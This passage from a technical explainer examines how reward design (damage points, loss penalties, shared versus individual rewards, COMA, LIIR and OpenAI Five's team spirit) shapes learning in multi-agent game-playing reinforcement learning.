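They repeated the exercise with four rewards in a cooperative puzzle game and compared the results with those of their own method, which learns from a description of the goal instead of a reward. In both games, results differed far more between the best and worst rewards than between the best and worst goal descriptions. They conclude that results depend much less on how the goal is described than on how the reward is designed.

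The comparison in the combat game favours their method. The three rewards ranged from points for every hit to no reward until the end of the battle. The goals were zero total enemy health, zero health for each separate enemy, and no visible enemies alive. Even the last of these changes whenever a visible enemy dies, so all three goals were more informative than a reward for the outcome alone. The IPPO settings also came from earlier work, which had probably tuned them with the default reward. The experiment shows that feedback before the end of a battle can make a large difference to the same algorithm's results, but it doesn't establish that damage points are better than kill points.

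### Learning to fight without damage points

Some methods can learn from a sparse goal because they learn more from each defeat. Nimonkar and colleagues' method, ICRL, treats the situations that a team reached as if they had been its goals. If a team loses but halves the enemy's total health, its actions still serve as an example of how to halve the enemy's health. A network learns from many such examples which actions tend to lead to which later situations. The units then choose the actions that seem most likely to lead to zero enemy health.

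With this method, teams reached win rates between 84% and 100% on the five maps where IPPO had won no games. On 2s3z, the units at first fled to the edge of the map, where the enemy killed them. Later they stood still and shot at approaching enemies. By two million steps, the team had tried several strategies without winning once, and by four million it had learned to kite and focus fire. So teams can learn these tactics without rewards for damage or kills.

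The designers told ICRL to reduce total enemy health, which arguably gives it damage information in another form. Nimonkar and colleagues also tested a version without this hint on 2s3z. They gave the team one example of a complete set of observations, with every enemy's health set to zero and the other values taken from an arbitrary recorded battle. This version did even better. The observations still included each enemy's health, but nobody had singled it out or decided how much a kill was worth compared with a win.

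Reusing defeats in this way isn't enough by itself. Nimonkar and colleagues also tried four other algorithms that learn from situations the team reached. After eight million steps on 2s3z, those algorithms won between 0% and 38% of games, compared with 82% for ICRL. Nimonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to how ICRL represents actions and goals, which lets it apply what it learns about one goal to another. Osman and colleagues combined the same idea with PPO, the algorithm behind IPPO and MAPPO. The resulting method uses no reward, and IPPO with damage points roughly matched it across six SMAX scenarios.

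Zhang and colleagues used a very different learner, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They gave it the source code of SMAC and asked it to write a program to control the units. Codex could test its programs in up to 1,600 battles per map and revise them. For the win-or-lose version, the researchers removed the damage and kill rewards from the source code and the feedback. The resulting programs won every test battle on 3s_vs_5z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor, three of the maps where QMIX had won none with the win-or-lose reward.

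The coding agent could read in the code that shooting an enemy reduces the enemy's health, so it didn't have to discover this by accident. It could also examine records of its test battles to see how close a defeat had been. Damage points give an algorithm like QMIX a small part of this knowledge as numbers. Still, the agent's win rate on 8m_vs_9m was lower in the sparse version (55.7%) than in the dense one (85.3%). The dense results varied widely across three runs, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the reward.

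### When damage points arrive late too

A damage reward is frequent only if the team can easily find targets. In SMAC, the enemy comes to the team, so even units that stand still soon have something to shoot at, but in the large battles of Farquhar and colleagues, the team first has to search for the enemy.

Random exploration is a slow way to reach the enemy. After n random moves in four directions, a unit is typically about √n moves from where it started. It therefore needs about 400 random moves to get 20 moves away, a distance it could walk directly in 20. The four SMAC maps that Zhang and colleagues used have time limits between 120 and 400 steps. If the enemy waited 20 moves away, many battles would end without a shot, and the damage reward would be zero, as would a reward for winning.

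A unit that finds the enemy may arrive alone and die quickly. If the reward subtracts points for the team's own losses, the unit first learns that finding the enemy lowers its reward. Designers can add points for exploring or approaching the enemy, but these, like points for damage, are a proxy for winning, and a team can collect them without fighting well.

### The case for each reward

The main argument for damage rewards is that ordinary algorithms can learn from them with a practical amount of training. Using the same reward across papers also makes their results comparable. Changing only the reward lowered QMIX's win rate on 8m_vs_9m from 94.8% to zero, a larger difference than most new algorithms could make. A researcher who tests a new algorithm with one reward and compares it with baseline results from a paper that used another could easily mistake the effect of the reward for that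 of the algorithm.

Supporters of sparse rewards are more concerned with what a team learns once it is able to learn. Nimonkar and colleagues argue that dense rewards confine agents to solutions that people already know. Osman and colleagues warn that dense rewards build in the designer's biases and invite reward hacking. They consider teams especially vulnerable because a shared reward must also help determine what each agent contributed, and a small mistake in that reward can lead to degenerate cooperation. If the reward is only for winning, the designer doesn't have to decide how many points of damage a victory is worth.

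It is harder to say whether win-or-lose rewards produce better teams. Testing this would require comparing a competent team trained on damage with a competent team trained only on wins, and standard algorithms mostly fail to produce the second. The closest evidence comes from SMAX, where IPPO with damage points scored similarly to Osman and colleagues' reward-free method. Damage points therefore don't seem to have reduced the team's wins by much on those scenarios.

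## How weights and sharing change team behaviour

A designer who rewards damage must also decide how heavily to penalise the team's own losses, and whether to reward each unit separately or give the whole team the same reward. Both choices affect how a trained team fights and whether an untrained team learns to fight at all. Most of the experimental evidence concerns whether teams learn to fight.

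### What a loss penalty does to the points

SMAC's optional loss penalties subtract 1 point from the reward for each point of health the team loses and 10 points for each of its units that dies, with both amounts multiplied by a weight. The default weight is 0.5.

The table applies three weights to the three-against-three Marine battle, before scaling and discounting. The narrow win, narrow loss and rout come from the earlier examples. In the remaining row, the team stays out of range until time runs out.

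| Outcome | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow win | 365 | 297.5 | 230 |
| Narrow loss | 150 | 67.5 | −15 |
| No fighting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rout | 0 | −82.5 | −165 |

With a weight of zero, the team never loses points by fighting. A Marine that fires one shot before it dies adds 6 points, so the team has good reason to sacrifice its own units to deal damage. This suits a benchmark in which only victory counts and survivors have no later use.

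With a weight of 1, a narrow loss earns less than hiding. If every fight ends in either the narrow win or the rout, fighting earns more on average than staying out of range only when the team wins more than 22% of its battles at a weight of 0.5, or 42% at a weight of 1. An untrained team wins almost none. SMAC's scripted enemy comes looking for the team, so hiding may not work for long, but even delaying a loss is worthwhile because later penalties are discounted.

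With a weight of 0.5, a narrow loss still earns points, so a team can learn to prefer fighting before it has ever won a battle.

A loss penalty has much less influence on the choice between safe and risky ways of fighting. At a weight of 1, the risky manoeuvre from the earlier example must work 38% of the time to match a reliable narrow loss, compared with 41% at a weight of zero. The penalty lowers the reward for a narrow loss and for a rout by the same 165 points, so it hardly helps a team break the habit of losing narrowly.

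The incentive to protect wounded units comes mainly from the penalty for deaths. A shot that removes 6 health carries the same penalty whichever Marine it hits, unless it kills that Marine. At a weight of 1, the team loses 6 points when the shot hits a healthy Marine and 16 when it kills a Marine with 6 health left, so it loses 10 fewer points if the wounded Marine steps back and a healthy one takes the shot. Even the default reward gives the team an indirect reason to do this, because a Marine with 6 health does as much damage per shot as a healthy one and can keep earning damage points if it survives.

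### When each unit learns to hold back

A loss penalty also causes a problem when several units have to attack together. *UneVEn* illustrates this with two predators that must act at the same moment to catch their prey. In the table, the example becomes two Marines that can beat an enemy together but lose badly if one attacks alone. Both Marines receive the reward shown.

| | Teammate attacks | Teammate holds back |
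|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 | −15 |
| Hold back | −15 | 0 |

The best plan is for both to attack. But suppose each Marine has three actions (attack, move left and move right) and at first picks among them at random. Its teammate then attacks a third of the time, so attacking earns an average of ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 15 = −6.7, and holding back earns −⅓ × 15 = −5. Each Marine therefore learns that holding back is better. In this problem, called relative overgeneralisation, an agent judges an action by its average result with teammates that are still exploring, and so avoids its part in the best joint plan.

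More generally, let r be the reward for attacking together, p the penalty for attacking alone and q the probability that the teammate attacks. Holding back looks better when

qr − (1 − q)p < −qp

which simplifies to r < p(1/q − 2). If the teammate attacks a third of the time, this happens whenever the penalty is larger than the reward. If it attacks three times in seven, the penalty has to be more than three times the reward. If it attacks at least half the time, no penalty is large enough.

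Once the Marines start to hold back, the problem gets worse because each sees its teammate attack less often. When the teammate attacks only 10% of the time, attacking earns an average of −12.5 and holding back earns −1.5, so the gap has grown from less than 2 points to 11. The calculation also leaves out rewards the Marines can earn later in the battle. In *UneVEn*'s example, catching or trying to catch the prey ends the episode, so any future reward makes moving away look even better.

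QMIX has a second problem with this table. Attacking improves the team's result if the teammate attacks and worsens it if the teammate holds back. QMIX can't represent this reversal because, in its mixing network, a higher value for one unit's action never reduces the team's value. VDN, a simpler algorithm that adds the units' values together, can't represent it either. Both can only learn one preference, which fits the situations that occur most often. Early in training, those are the ones where the teammate holds back.

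Without the penalty, the reversal disappears and attacking is never the worse choice. According to *UneVEn*, SMAC's designers had QMIX in mind and deliberately left the team's own losses out of the default reward for this reason. Shimon Whiteson is an author of both papers, so this explanation is probably more than a guess.

### Small and large penalties in experiments

*UneVEn* first tested the idea in a grid world where eight predators hunt three prey. To earn the team 1 point, three predators must surround a prey and try to capture it at the same moment. If only one or two try, the team loses p points.

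VDN and QMIX both solved the task with no penalty, and VDN still solved it with a penalty of 0.004. Both failed at 0.008 and above, so a penalty of less than 1% of the reward stopped them from learning, far below the threshold in the two-agent example. Part of the reason is that three agents rarely coordinate by accident. If three predators surround a prey and each picks among six actions at random, they produce 90 failed attempts for every capture. The same one-step calculation puts the threshold at 1/24, or about 0.04. Predators can also waste attempts when fewer than three of them are near the prey, and they can repeat the mistake many times because a failed attempt doesn't end the episode.

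*UneVEn* keeps the penalty but changes how the agents explore. Its network predicts which rewarded events, such as a capture or a failed attempt, will follow an action, separately from the points each event is worth. Multiplying these predictions by different weights gives the action's value under different rewards. The agents train on several random sets of weights close to the real one, some with a penalty small enough for the agents to learn from. Early in training, the agents choose most of their actions according to these related rewards, so they attempt captures together more often. In the two-Marine example, this is like raising the teammate's attack rate from a third towards a half. By the end of the exploration stage, the agents act only on the real reward.

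This method solved the task at all four penalties, up to 0.016. After training at a penalty of 0.004, the agents could also adapt to much larger penalties without further training, because only the weights had changed. They made an average of 1.75 failed attempts per episode when the new penalty was 0.2, and 1.2 when it was 0.5 or 1. Teams trained with other methods at 0.004 did badly under the larger penalties because they hadn't learned to avoid failed attempts, and a team can succeed without learning this when the penalty is small.

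In SMAC, the results depended strongly on the weight. With a weight of 0.5, VDN and QMIX won almost all their battles on the maps *UneVEn* tested. With a weight of 1, they failed on many maps, as did three newer algorithms designed to overcome the limits of QMIX and VDN. Even 8m, which is considered an easy map under the default reward, became very hard. *UneVEn*'s method did better than the others on every map tested.

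*UneVEn* attributes these failures to relative overgeneralisation. This is plausible but hard to distinguish from the simpler possibility that the penalty itself discourages fighting. A single commander controlling all the Marines would also lose 165 points in a rout and nothing by hiding, so it might learn to avoid fighting even without a coordination problem. Exploring under a lighter penalty would help in either case. The experiments clearly show that the heavier penalty prevented learning, but not how much poor coordination between units contributed.

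Teams can also perform better with the penalised reward, though the penalty itself may not be the reason. *UneVEn* mentions that an earlier paper, *QTRAN++* (2020), had found better performance with this reward. In *UneVEn*'s own comparison, VDN and QMIX performed about the same with the default and penalised rewards on most maps. On some maps, they did better with the penalised version, at a weight of zero as well as at 0.5. At a weight of zero, the team's losses are not penalised, so something else must have helped.

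*UneVEn* suggests that the absolute value in the default reward may cause problems, since it can turn a rise in enemy health into a positive reward. Switching to the penalised version removes the absolute value, whatever weight the penalties have. An improvement after the switch is therefore poor evidence that penalising teams for their own losses makes them fight better.

### Goliaths that learned to flee first

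Agents can learn despite a large loss penalty. Shao and colleagues trained three Goliaths against six Zealots with heavy penalties for damage and lost units, and the Goliaths eventually won every test battle.

Early in training, the Goliaths died quickly. Their battles then became much longer, and shortened again as the Goliaths began to win. Shao and colleagues explain that the units first learned to run away because they lost points for taking damage, then learned that attacking earned points, and finally learned to balance the two. The battle lengths fit this account but don't by themselves show what the units learned from each part of the reward.

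A second scenario supports this. When three Goliaths trained from scratch against 20 Zerglings, their battles again grew longer and then shorter, and they still won less than 60% of them after 4,000 episodes. When they started from the network trained against Zealots, battles lasted 200 to 400 steps throughout training, and the win rate reached 100%. Units that already knew how to fight seem to have skipped the stage of running away. If so, the loss penalty does most of its harm early in training, and a designer could avoid much of it by training on an easier battle first or by increasing the penalty gradually.

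The Goliaths also had several advantages over the SMAC teams. They have a range of five and Zealots have a range of one, so kiting works well. The attack action automatically picks the weakest enemy in range, so the units focus fire without having to learn it. One Goliath can make progress by itself, which makes relative overgeneralisation less likely. The small penalty for moving towards empty areas discouraged the units from fleeing, and Shao and colleagues say it had an impressive effect on learning.

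After training, the Goliaths still tended to move to the edge of the map to avoid the enemy, and they sometimes moved back and forth instead of helping a teammate. The penalties could explain both habits, but Shao and colleagues didn't train a team without them, so the cause is uncertain.

The student project *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames* found a similar problem in a wargame. Rewards that weighted losses more heavily or penalised actions suppressed exploration and led to more timeouts, without improving the agents' strategy.

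### Individual rewards and competition for kills

In SMAC, every unit receives the team's reward, whereas in Farama Foundation's *Battle*, a game in the MAgent2 library, each agent earns points only for what it does itself. Two teams of 81 agents fight on a grid. An agent earns 5 for killing an opponent and 0.2 for hitting one. It loses 0.005 for every step, 0.1 for dying and 0.1 for every attack, whether or not the attack hits an opponent. According to Farama Foundation, coordination is difficult because agents earn nothing for their neighbours' performance.

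One reason for this is how the points for a kill are divided. An agent has 10 health and each hit removes 2, so five quick hits kill it. After subtracting the penalty for attacking, each of the first four hits earns 0.1 points and the fifth earns 5.1. Whoever lands the last hit gets 93% of the points for the kill, even if four teammates landed the others. An agent can gain by letting its neighbours weaken an enemy and then landing the last hit, but if they all wait, nobody starts the attack.

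Competition for kills doesn't always hurt the team. The large bonus also draws agents towards wounded enemies, so several of them may attack the same target without meaning to cooperate. The documentation gives no experiment showing which effect is stronger. Individual rewards also don't necessarily make agents protect themselves. In *Battle*, the penalty for dying is only as large as the reward for one hit on an opponent, so an agent loses little by taking risks except the chance to earn points later.

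Individual damage rewards don't credit an agent for helping a teammate deal damage. A Medivac would earn nothing for healing. A Stalker that leads Zealots away while its teammates shoot would earn less than they do, although the plan depends on the Stalker. Foerster and colleagues say that individual rewards often fail to encourage agents to sacrifice themselves for the good of the team.

Individual penalties can also make it harder to learn to attack together. Suppose the penalty for attacking alone in the two-Marine example is 6, and the teammate attacks a third of the time. If the Marines share the reward, attacking gives an average reward of −0.7 and holding back gives −2, because a Marine that holds back is also penalised when its teammate attacks alone. Each therefore learns to attack. If only the Marine that attacks alone is penalised, attacking still gives −0.7 but holding back gives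 zero, so each learns to hold back.

### Why a shared reward can produce lazy agents

A shared reward avoids competition for kills, but an agent can receive it while contributing little. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) warn in *Generating individual intrinsic reward for cooperative multiagent reinforcement learning* that a single team reward may lead to this lazy agent problem.

An agent can become lazy because it can't tell whether its actions help, although the word "lazy" suggests that it is trying to avoid effort. Suppose ten Marines each shoot on half of their steps, and every shot removes 6 health. A Marine that decides to shoot adds 6 points to the team's damage on that step. Its nine teammates' choices make that damage vary with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the effect of its own shot is hard to detect. In a team of 27, the standard deviation is about 15, so a Marine needs nearly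 three times as much experience to detect the same effect with the same confidence.

Early success can make this worse. If four Marines learn to win most battles before the fifth has learned anything useful, the fifth receives a high return even when it stands still. If it explores, it may lower the team's return by getting in the way or drawing enemies towards its teammates. It may therefore learn to do nothing, even though it could eventually have helped the team win more often.

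A unit can be inactive without being lazy in this sense. A wounded Marine may be right to stay back, and a unit away from the fighting may be distracting the enemy. Shao and colleagues' Goliaths sometimes failed to help their teammates, but their rewards depended on their own attacks and health, so a shared reward can't explain this. To show that a unit is lazy, a researcher would need to compare the team's results with and without its contribution.

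Designers can mix individual and team rewards, as OpenAI did in Dota 2 with a weight it called "team spirit". They can also keep the team reward and estimate how much each unit contributed to it.

### How COMA isolates one unit's contribution

COMA builds on an older idea called difference rewards. A unit's contribution is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that unit had taken a default action, such as standing still, and everyone else had acted the same. Calculating this requires a simulator that can replay the same moment, and someone has to choose the default action. StarCraft can't easily replay a battle this way, so COMA uses a neural network, called the critic, to estimate what would have happened.

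The critic sees the whole battlefield during training and estimates Q(s, u), the team's return if the units take the joint action u in state s. For each unit a, COMA then calculates an advantage:

Aᵃ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

The term u⁻ᵃ represents the teammates' actions, u′ runs through the actions that unit a could have taken, and πᵃ(u′) is the probability its policy gives to each. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which is the critic's average estimate of the return if the unit picks its action again from its policy while its teammates' actions stay the same.

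Suppose a Marine's teammates are shooting at enemy B, and the critic gives these estimates:

| Marine's action | Probability | Estimated team return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack B | 50% | 12 | +2 |
| Attack C | 25% | 10 | 0 |
| Retreat | 25% | 6 | −4 |

The baseline is 0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 10. If the Marine retreats, its advantage is −4, so training makes retreating less likely in that situation.

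A more common baseline averages over the teammates' choices as well as the Marine's. If that average is 5, a retreat with an estimated return of 6 gets an advantage of +1, and training makes retreating more likely. The Marine gets credit because its teammates shot well. COMA uses the same teammates' actions in both terms of the subtraction, so if those actions had raised all three estimates by 5 points, the Marine's advantages wouldn't change.

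Subtracting the baseline doesn't change what the team learns to maximise. The baseline b depends on the teammates' actions but not on the action the unit actually took. The probabilities of a unit's actions always add up to 1, so the baseline's average effect on the update is

Σ πᵃ(u) ∇ log πᵃ(u) · b = b · ∇ Σ πᵃ(u) = b · ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the direction in which training changes the policy's parameters. The baseline makes each unit's updates less noisy without changing their average direction, so a unit can still sacrifice itself if that increases the team's return.

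COMA also keeps the amount of calculation small. Three Marines with eight actions each have 512 joint actions, but the critic takes two Marines' actions as input and estimates the value of each of the third's eight actions. One pass through the network therefore provides everything needed for that Marine's baseline.

### How much the baseline helped

Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with simpler versions of the algorithm, all trained on the same shared damage reward. The table gives average win rates from 35 training runs. In the first version, each unit's critic uses only what that unit can see. In the second, a central critic uses information about the whole battlefield, but the baseline also averages over the teammates' actions.

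| Battle | Individual critics | Central critic with ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines a side | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 Marines a side | 58% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 Wraiths a side | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots a side | 19% | 39% | 47% |

The counterfactual baseline seems useful, but "crucial", as Foerster and colleagues call it, is a strong word for its effect. It improved the average win rate by between 4 and 10 percentage points across the four battles, while giving the critic a view of the whole battlefield improved it by between 13 and 27 points. The 95% confidence intervals for COMA and the version with the ordinary baseline also overlap in every battle except the one with Wraiths.

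The experiment also doesn't show whether COMA reduced laziness, because Foerster and colleagues measured how often teams won and how quickly they learned, not how much each unit contributed. Better credit assignment is a reasonable explanation for the improvement, but they didn't observe it directly. In the last battle, COMA's win rate was 47%, well below the 63% of a simple scripted team that ran forward and focused its fire.

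### Learning a separate reward for each unit

*LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives each unit an additional reward that changes during training. A neural network learns this reward for each unit at each step, so the designer doesn't choose how many points a unit should get for healing, retreating or landing the last shot. The reward is called intrinsic because it comes from the learning system rather than the game.

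LIIR has two learning processes. In the first, each unit has its own critic, called a proxy critic, which takes the unit's intrinsic reward into account. The unit changes its policy in the direction this critic recommends. In the second, the algorithm changes the intrinsic rewards to increase the team's original return. If θ stands for the parameters of the units' policies and η for those of the intrinsic rewards, the second process follows the chain rule:

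change in team return per change in η = (change in team return per change in θ) × (change in θ per change in η)

If a slightly higher intrinsic reward would make a wounded Marine retreat more often, the algorithm raises that reward when the retreats increase the team's return and lowers it when they reduce the return. A unit can therefore receive intrinsic reward for an action that earns the team nothing at that moment, but the algorithm's updates favour keeping that reward only if it helps the team earn more overall.

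The approach extends Zheng, Oh and Singh's single-agent method from *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, which treats the best intrinsic reward as the one that leads an agent to do best on its actual task. Applying this to a team is harder because many units' rewards affect one result, and the algorithm has to calculate how changing one unit's reward would affect the whole team's return.

Du and colleagues tested LIIR on four StarCraft II maps (3m, 8m, 2s3z and 3s5z) and reported that it outperformed QMIX, COMA and simpler algorithms. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), reviewers agreed that LIIR showed clear benefits on these maps, but one wanted to see it tested on more tasks. At least two of the four maps, 8m and 3s5z, are easy SMAC maps, so the results provide little evidence about whether individual rewards help with the hardest coordination problems.

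Du and colleagues also examined the rewards LIIR had learned and concluded that they were insightful. The same reviewer was less convinced that they made the units behave differently from one another, which was the reason for having separate rewards. The reviewer also pointed out that many of the reward curves overlapped. Marines in similar positions may deserve similar rewards, so overlap isn't necessarily a fault, but it makes it harder to attribute the higher scores to a division of roles. The extra learned reward might also have helped by giving all the units more frequent feedback.

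*AIIR-MIX* (2023) develops the idea further by calculating each unit's intrinsic reward with an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give different inputs. A second network combines this reward with the team reward in a way that can change during a battle, whereas earlier methods simply added the two. *AIIR-MIX* reports better results than several leading algorithms in StarCraft II, and that tests with parts of the method removed confirmed that both additions helped.

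COMA and LIIR both still maximise the team's return, which in these StarCraft experiments came from damage points. If a team can earn more by collecting damage points than by winning, giving each unit the right credit may just help the team collect them more efficiently.

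## Shaped rewards in Dota 2 and Honor of Kings

A SMAC battle ends when one army is dead, so a team that keeps killing enemies will eventually win. In Dota 2 and Honor of Kings, dead heroes come back after a delay, and a team wins only by destroying the enemy's main building, so it can get most of the kills and still lose. Reward designers therefore have to decide how much to reward a kill compared with gold, towers and other progress towards winning.

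*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that learned to play Dota 2. Two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Computer-controlled fighters called creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes defended by towers. Heroes gain gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, which makes them stronger. A team wins by destroying the other's main building, the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which each agent makes around 20,000 decisions, compared with a few hundred in a SMAC battle.

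Honor of Kings, a mobile game from Tencent, works in much the same way. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that it has a smaller map, fewer skills for each hero and usually shorter games.

### OpenAI Five's rewards

Five copies of the same neural network controlled OpenAI Five's heroes. The network trained for ten months, mostly against its current version and sometimes against older ones. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Human players abandoned 3,140 of those games, and OpenAI Five won 99% of the rest.

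Berner and colleagues wanted to maximise the probability of winning, but they trained the agents on a longer list of rewards. They wrote the list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. These are its main entries:

| Event | Points | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
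| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | The hero that gains it |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero itself |
| Dying | −1 | The hero itself |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that gets the kill |

For buildings, the team earns two-thirds of the points gradually as the building loses health and the rest when it is destroyed. A team that damages a tower but has to retreat therefore still earns some points, as a SMAC team does for wounding an enemy.

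A hero's own health counts for more when it is nearly dead. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has

x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴

points for health. Losing the first tenth of its health costs it 0.10 points, and losing the last tenth costs 0.44. SMAC's optional penalty, by contrast, is the same for every point of health. Berner and colleagues never tuned this function.

### Why a kill has a negative weight

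The list subtracts 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, although kills usually help the team. Berner and colleagues explain that the gold and experience from a kill already earn a very high reward, and the negative weight reduces the total.

Suppose a kill brings a hero 300 gold and 400 experience. The gold earns 1.8 points and the experience 0.8, for a total of 2.6. The correction lowers this to 2 points, which still gives the hero a clear reason to get the kill. A designer who overlooked the gold and experience and added a 1-point bonus for kills would reward the same kill twice, and the hero would earn 3.6 points. It would then be more willing to chase an enemy across the map instead of attacking a tower.

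The list makes a smaller correction for the last hit on a creep, which earns the hero the creep's gold. It subtracts 0.16 points, leaving a total of about 0.4. In both cases, the weight on an event is only part of what an agent earns from it, so a negative weight doesn't mean the agent learns to avoid the event.

Berner and colleagues say that testing every detail of such a large system was impractical. OpenAI Five's success therefore shows that a team can reach a very high level with these weights, but it doesn't show that a weight of −0.6 was better than a weight of zero.

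### Subtracting the enemy's rewards

The algorithm also subtracts the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero.

In the example, the dead hero loses 1 point, which lowers the enemy average by 0.2. Each hero on the killer's team therefore gains 0.2, giving the killer 2.2 points and the team 3 in total. The killer's 2 points also raise its team's average by 0.4, so each enemy hero loses 0.4. Including the 1 point for dying, the enemy team loses 3 points in total.

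The subtraction also rewards damage, which is not on the list. When a hero goes from full health to none, it loses 2 points and each hero on the other team gains 0.4. If the hero heals, the other team loses those points. Apart from small timing effects, a team therefore can't earn more by repeatedly wounding the same enemy, whereas SMAC's default reward keeps rewarding damage to shields that regenerate.

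In a post about an early version of the team, OpenAI (2018) wrote that it also used the subtraction to keep the agents from finding situations that benefit both sides. The same network plays for both teams in most training games, so a habit that earns points for both is easy to learn. Without the subtraction, two teams that each killed one enemy and lost one hero would both gain 2 − 1 = 1 point, and could keep trading kills for the rest of the game. The subtraction cancels these gains, so an even trade earns nothing.

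Subtracting the enemy team's rewards also penalizes hiding. A SMAC team that stays out of range earns zero, but a Dota 2 team that avoids every fight loses points whenever the enemy collects gold or destroys a tower. This may be one reason the penalty for dying didn't teach OpenAI Five to avoid fighting, though Berner and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Researchers still use rewards of this kind for games that are only about fighting. *Faynt* (2026) trains agents to play the one-on-one fighting game Melee. An agent gets 1 point for taking one of the opponent's lives and 0.01 for each percentage point of damage it deals, and loses the same amounts when it loses a life or takes damage. A player wins Melee by taking lives, so the designer has much less need to balance kills against other goals.

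### Rewards that shrink during the game

Heroes become far stronger over the course of a Dota 2 game. A hero that struggles to kill one creep at the start can later kill several with a single blow, so it earns much more reward per minute. In Usunier and colleagues' work on StarCraft, by contrast, rewards shrank as units died. In both games, the learning algorithm tends to concentrate on the part of the game with the largest rewards.

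Berner and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. A reward keeps 60% of its value after 10 minutes, 36% after 20 and 13% after 40. Their aim was to stop the agents from neglecting the early game, but the correction also changes what a fight is worth compared with a win. At the start, the 5 points for winning equal a little more than two of the cheapest towers. After 40 minutes, they equal about 17.

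Discounting limits how early the agents can learn from the 5 points for a win. Berner and colleagues set the discount by a time horizon, the delay at which a reward counts for about 37% of its value. They raised the horizon from 60 seconds to 840 during training. At 840 seconds, a win 30 minutes away counts for about 12% of its value, or 0.6 points. At 60 seconds, it counts for practically nothing, so in the first part of training the agents learned most of the game from the rewards for gold, health, kills and buildings.

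### Team spirit

Most of the rewards for fighting go to individual heroes, which makes it easier for each to learn what its own actions achieve but gives it little reason to help the others. OpenAI moved gradually from individual rewards to a shared one with a parameter it called team spirit, written τ:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the average of these rewards over the five heroes on its team, and rᵢ is the reward the hero learns from. Each hero keeps its own reward at τ = 0, and all five receive the average at τ = 1.

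Suppose a hero can either help a teammate get the kill from the earlier example, which would fail without help, or collect 167 gold, worth 1 point. The table gives the reward for each choice, including the 0.2 points that every hero gains when the enemy dies. The second column gives the teammate's reward.

| Team spirit | Getting the kill | Helping with the kill | Collecting the gold |
|---|---|---|---|
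| 0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.72 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The team earns 3 points from the kill and 1 from the gold, so it does better if the hero helps. But the hero itself earns more by helping only if team spirit is above two-thirds.

Higher team spirit also gives heroes less reason to chase kills for their own sake, because the killer's reward shrinks relative to the reward for a building. Every hero gets 2.25 points for one of the towers worth the least, whatever the value of τ. At τ = 0, the hero that gets the kill earns about as much from it as from the tower. At τ = 1, it earns almost four times as much from the tower as from the kill.

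OpenAI Five's team spirit started at 0.3 and ended at 1, where the reward is fully shared. Berner and colleagues later trained a second team, Rerun, from scratch with a simpler schedule that went from 0.3 to 0.8. Rerun matched OpenAI Five's skill before its team spirit was due to rise to 1, so reaching that level didn't require a fully shared reward.

Team spirit starts low because teammates add noise to a shared reward, and sharing can also lead to lazy agents. Berner and colleagues tested several values in short training runs and measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating calculated from game results. On their scale, random play is 0 and a team with a 10-point advantage wins about 85% of its games. A team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest. They expected 1 to be best later on, but the runs stopped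 far below the rating of 254 that OpenAI Five had when it beat the world champions.

A low team spirit may also have caused trouble with the Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that anyone can pick up. When Rerun's agents began to use it, their reward and skill fell. The original agents had no such problem, and Berner and colleagues suspect this was because they introduced the item only after raising team spirit to 1. If a teammate picks up the weapon, the rewards of individual heroes can change sharply while the team loses little.

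### Where the points and winning came apart

At one stage, OpenAI Five's heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight anyone who came near. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local minimum, a strategy better than any small variation but worse than some very different ones. Fighting as a group earned more in the short term, but the team gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes.

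To break the habit, OpenAI assigned each hero to certain lanes at random in training games and subtracted 0.15 points for every second it spent elsewhere. A hero lost about as many points for seven seconds in the wrong lane as for dying. A later comparison of training with and without these assignments found little benefit, so the agents might have given up the habit anyway. Grouping was a mistake when the other lanes were worth more, but it can also be a good strategy in Dota 2. OpenAI lists attacking with all five heroes among the advanced strategies that the agents learned with more training.

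While looking for a bug, a member of the team found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. The parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment in which team spirit varied from game to game. Berner and colleagues believe training missed this improvement because the modified agent won more often but earned about the same shaped reward.

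The gain was small, and nobody knows why zero was a good value for those parameters. Still, if the proposed explanation is right, even an agent this good could get better at winning in a way its reward didn't measure. The agent won more often without earning more points, the reverse of what could happen in the SMAC examples.

### Training on wins alone

OpenAI twice compared its shaped reward with a reward given only for winning or losing, first with one hero on each side and later with five.

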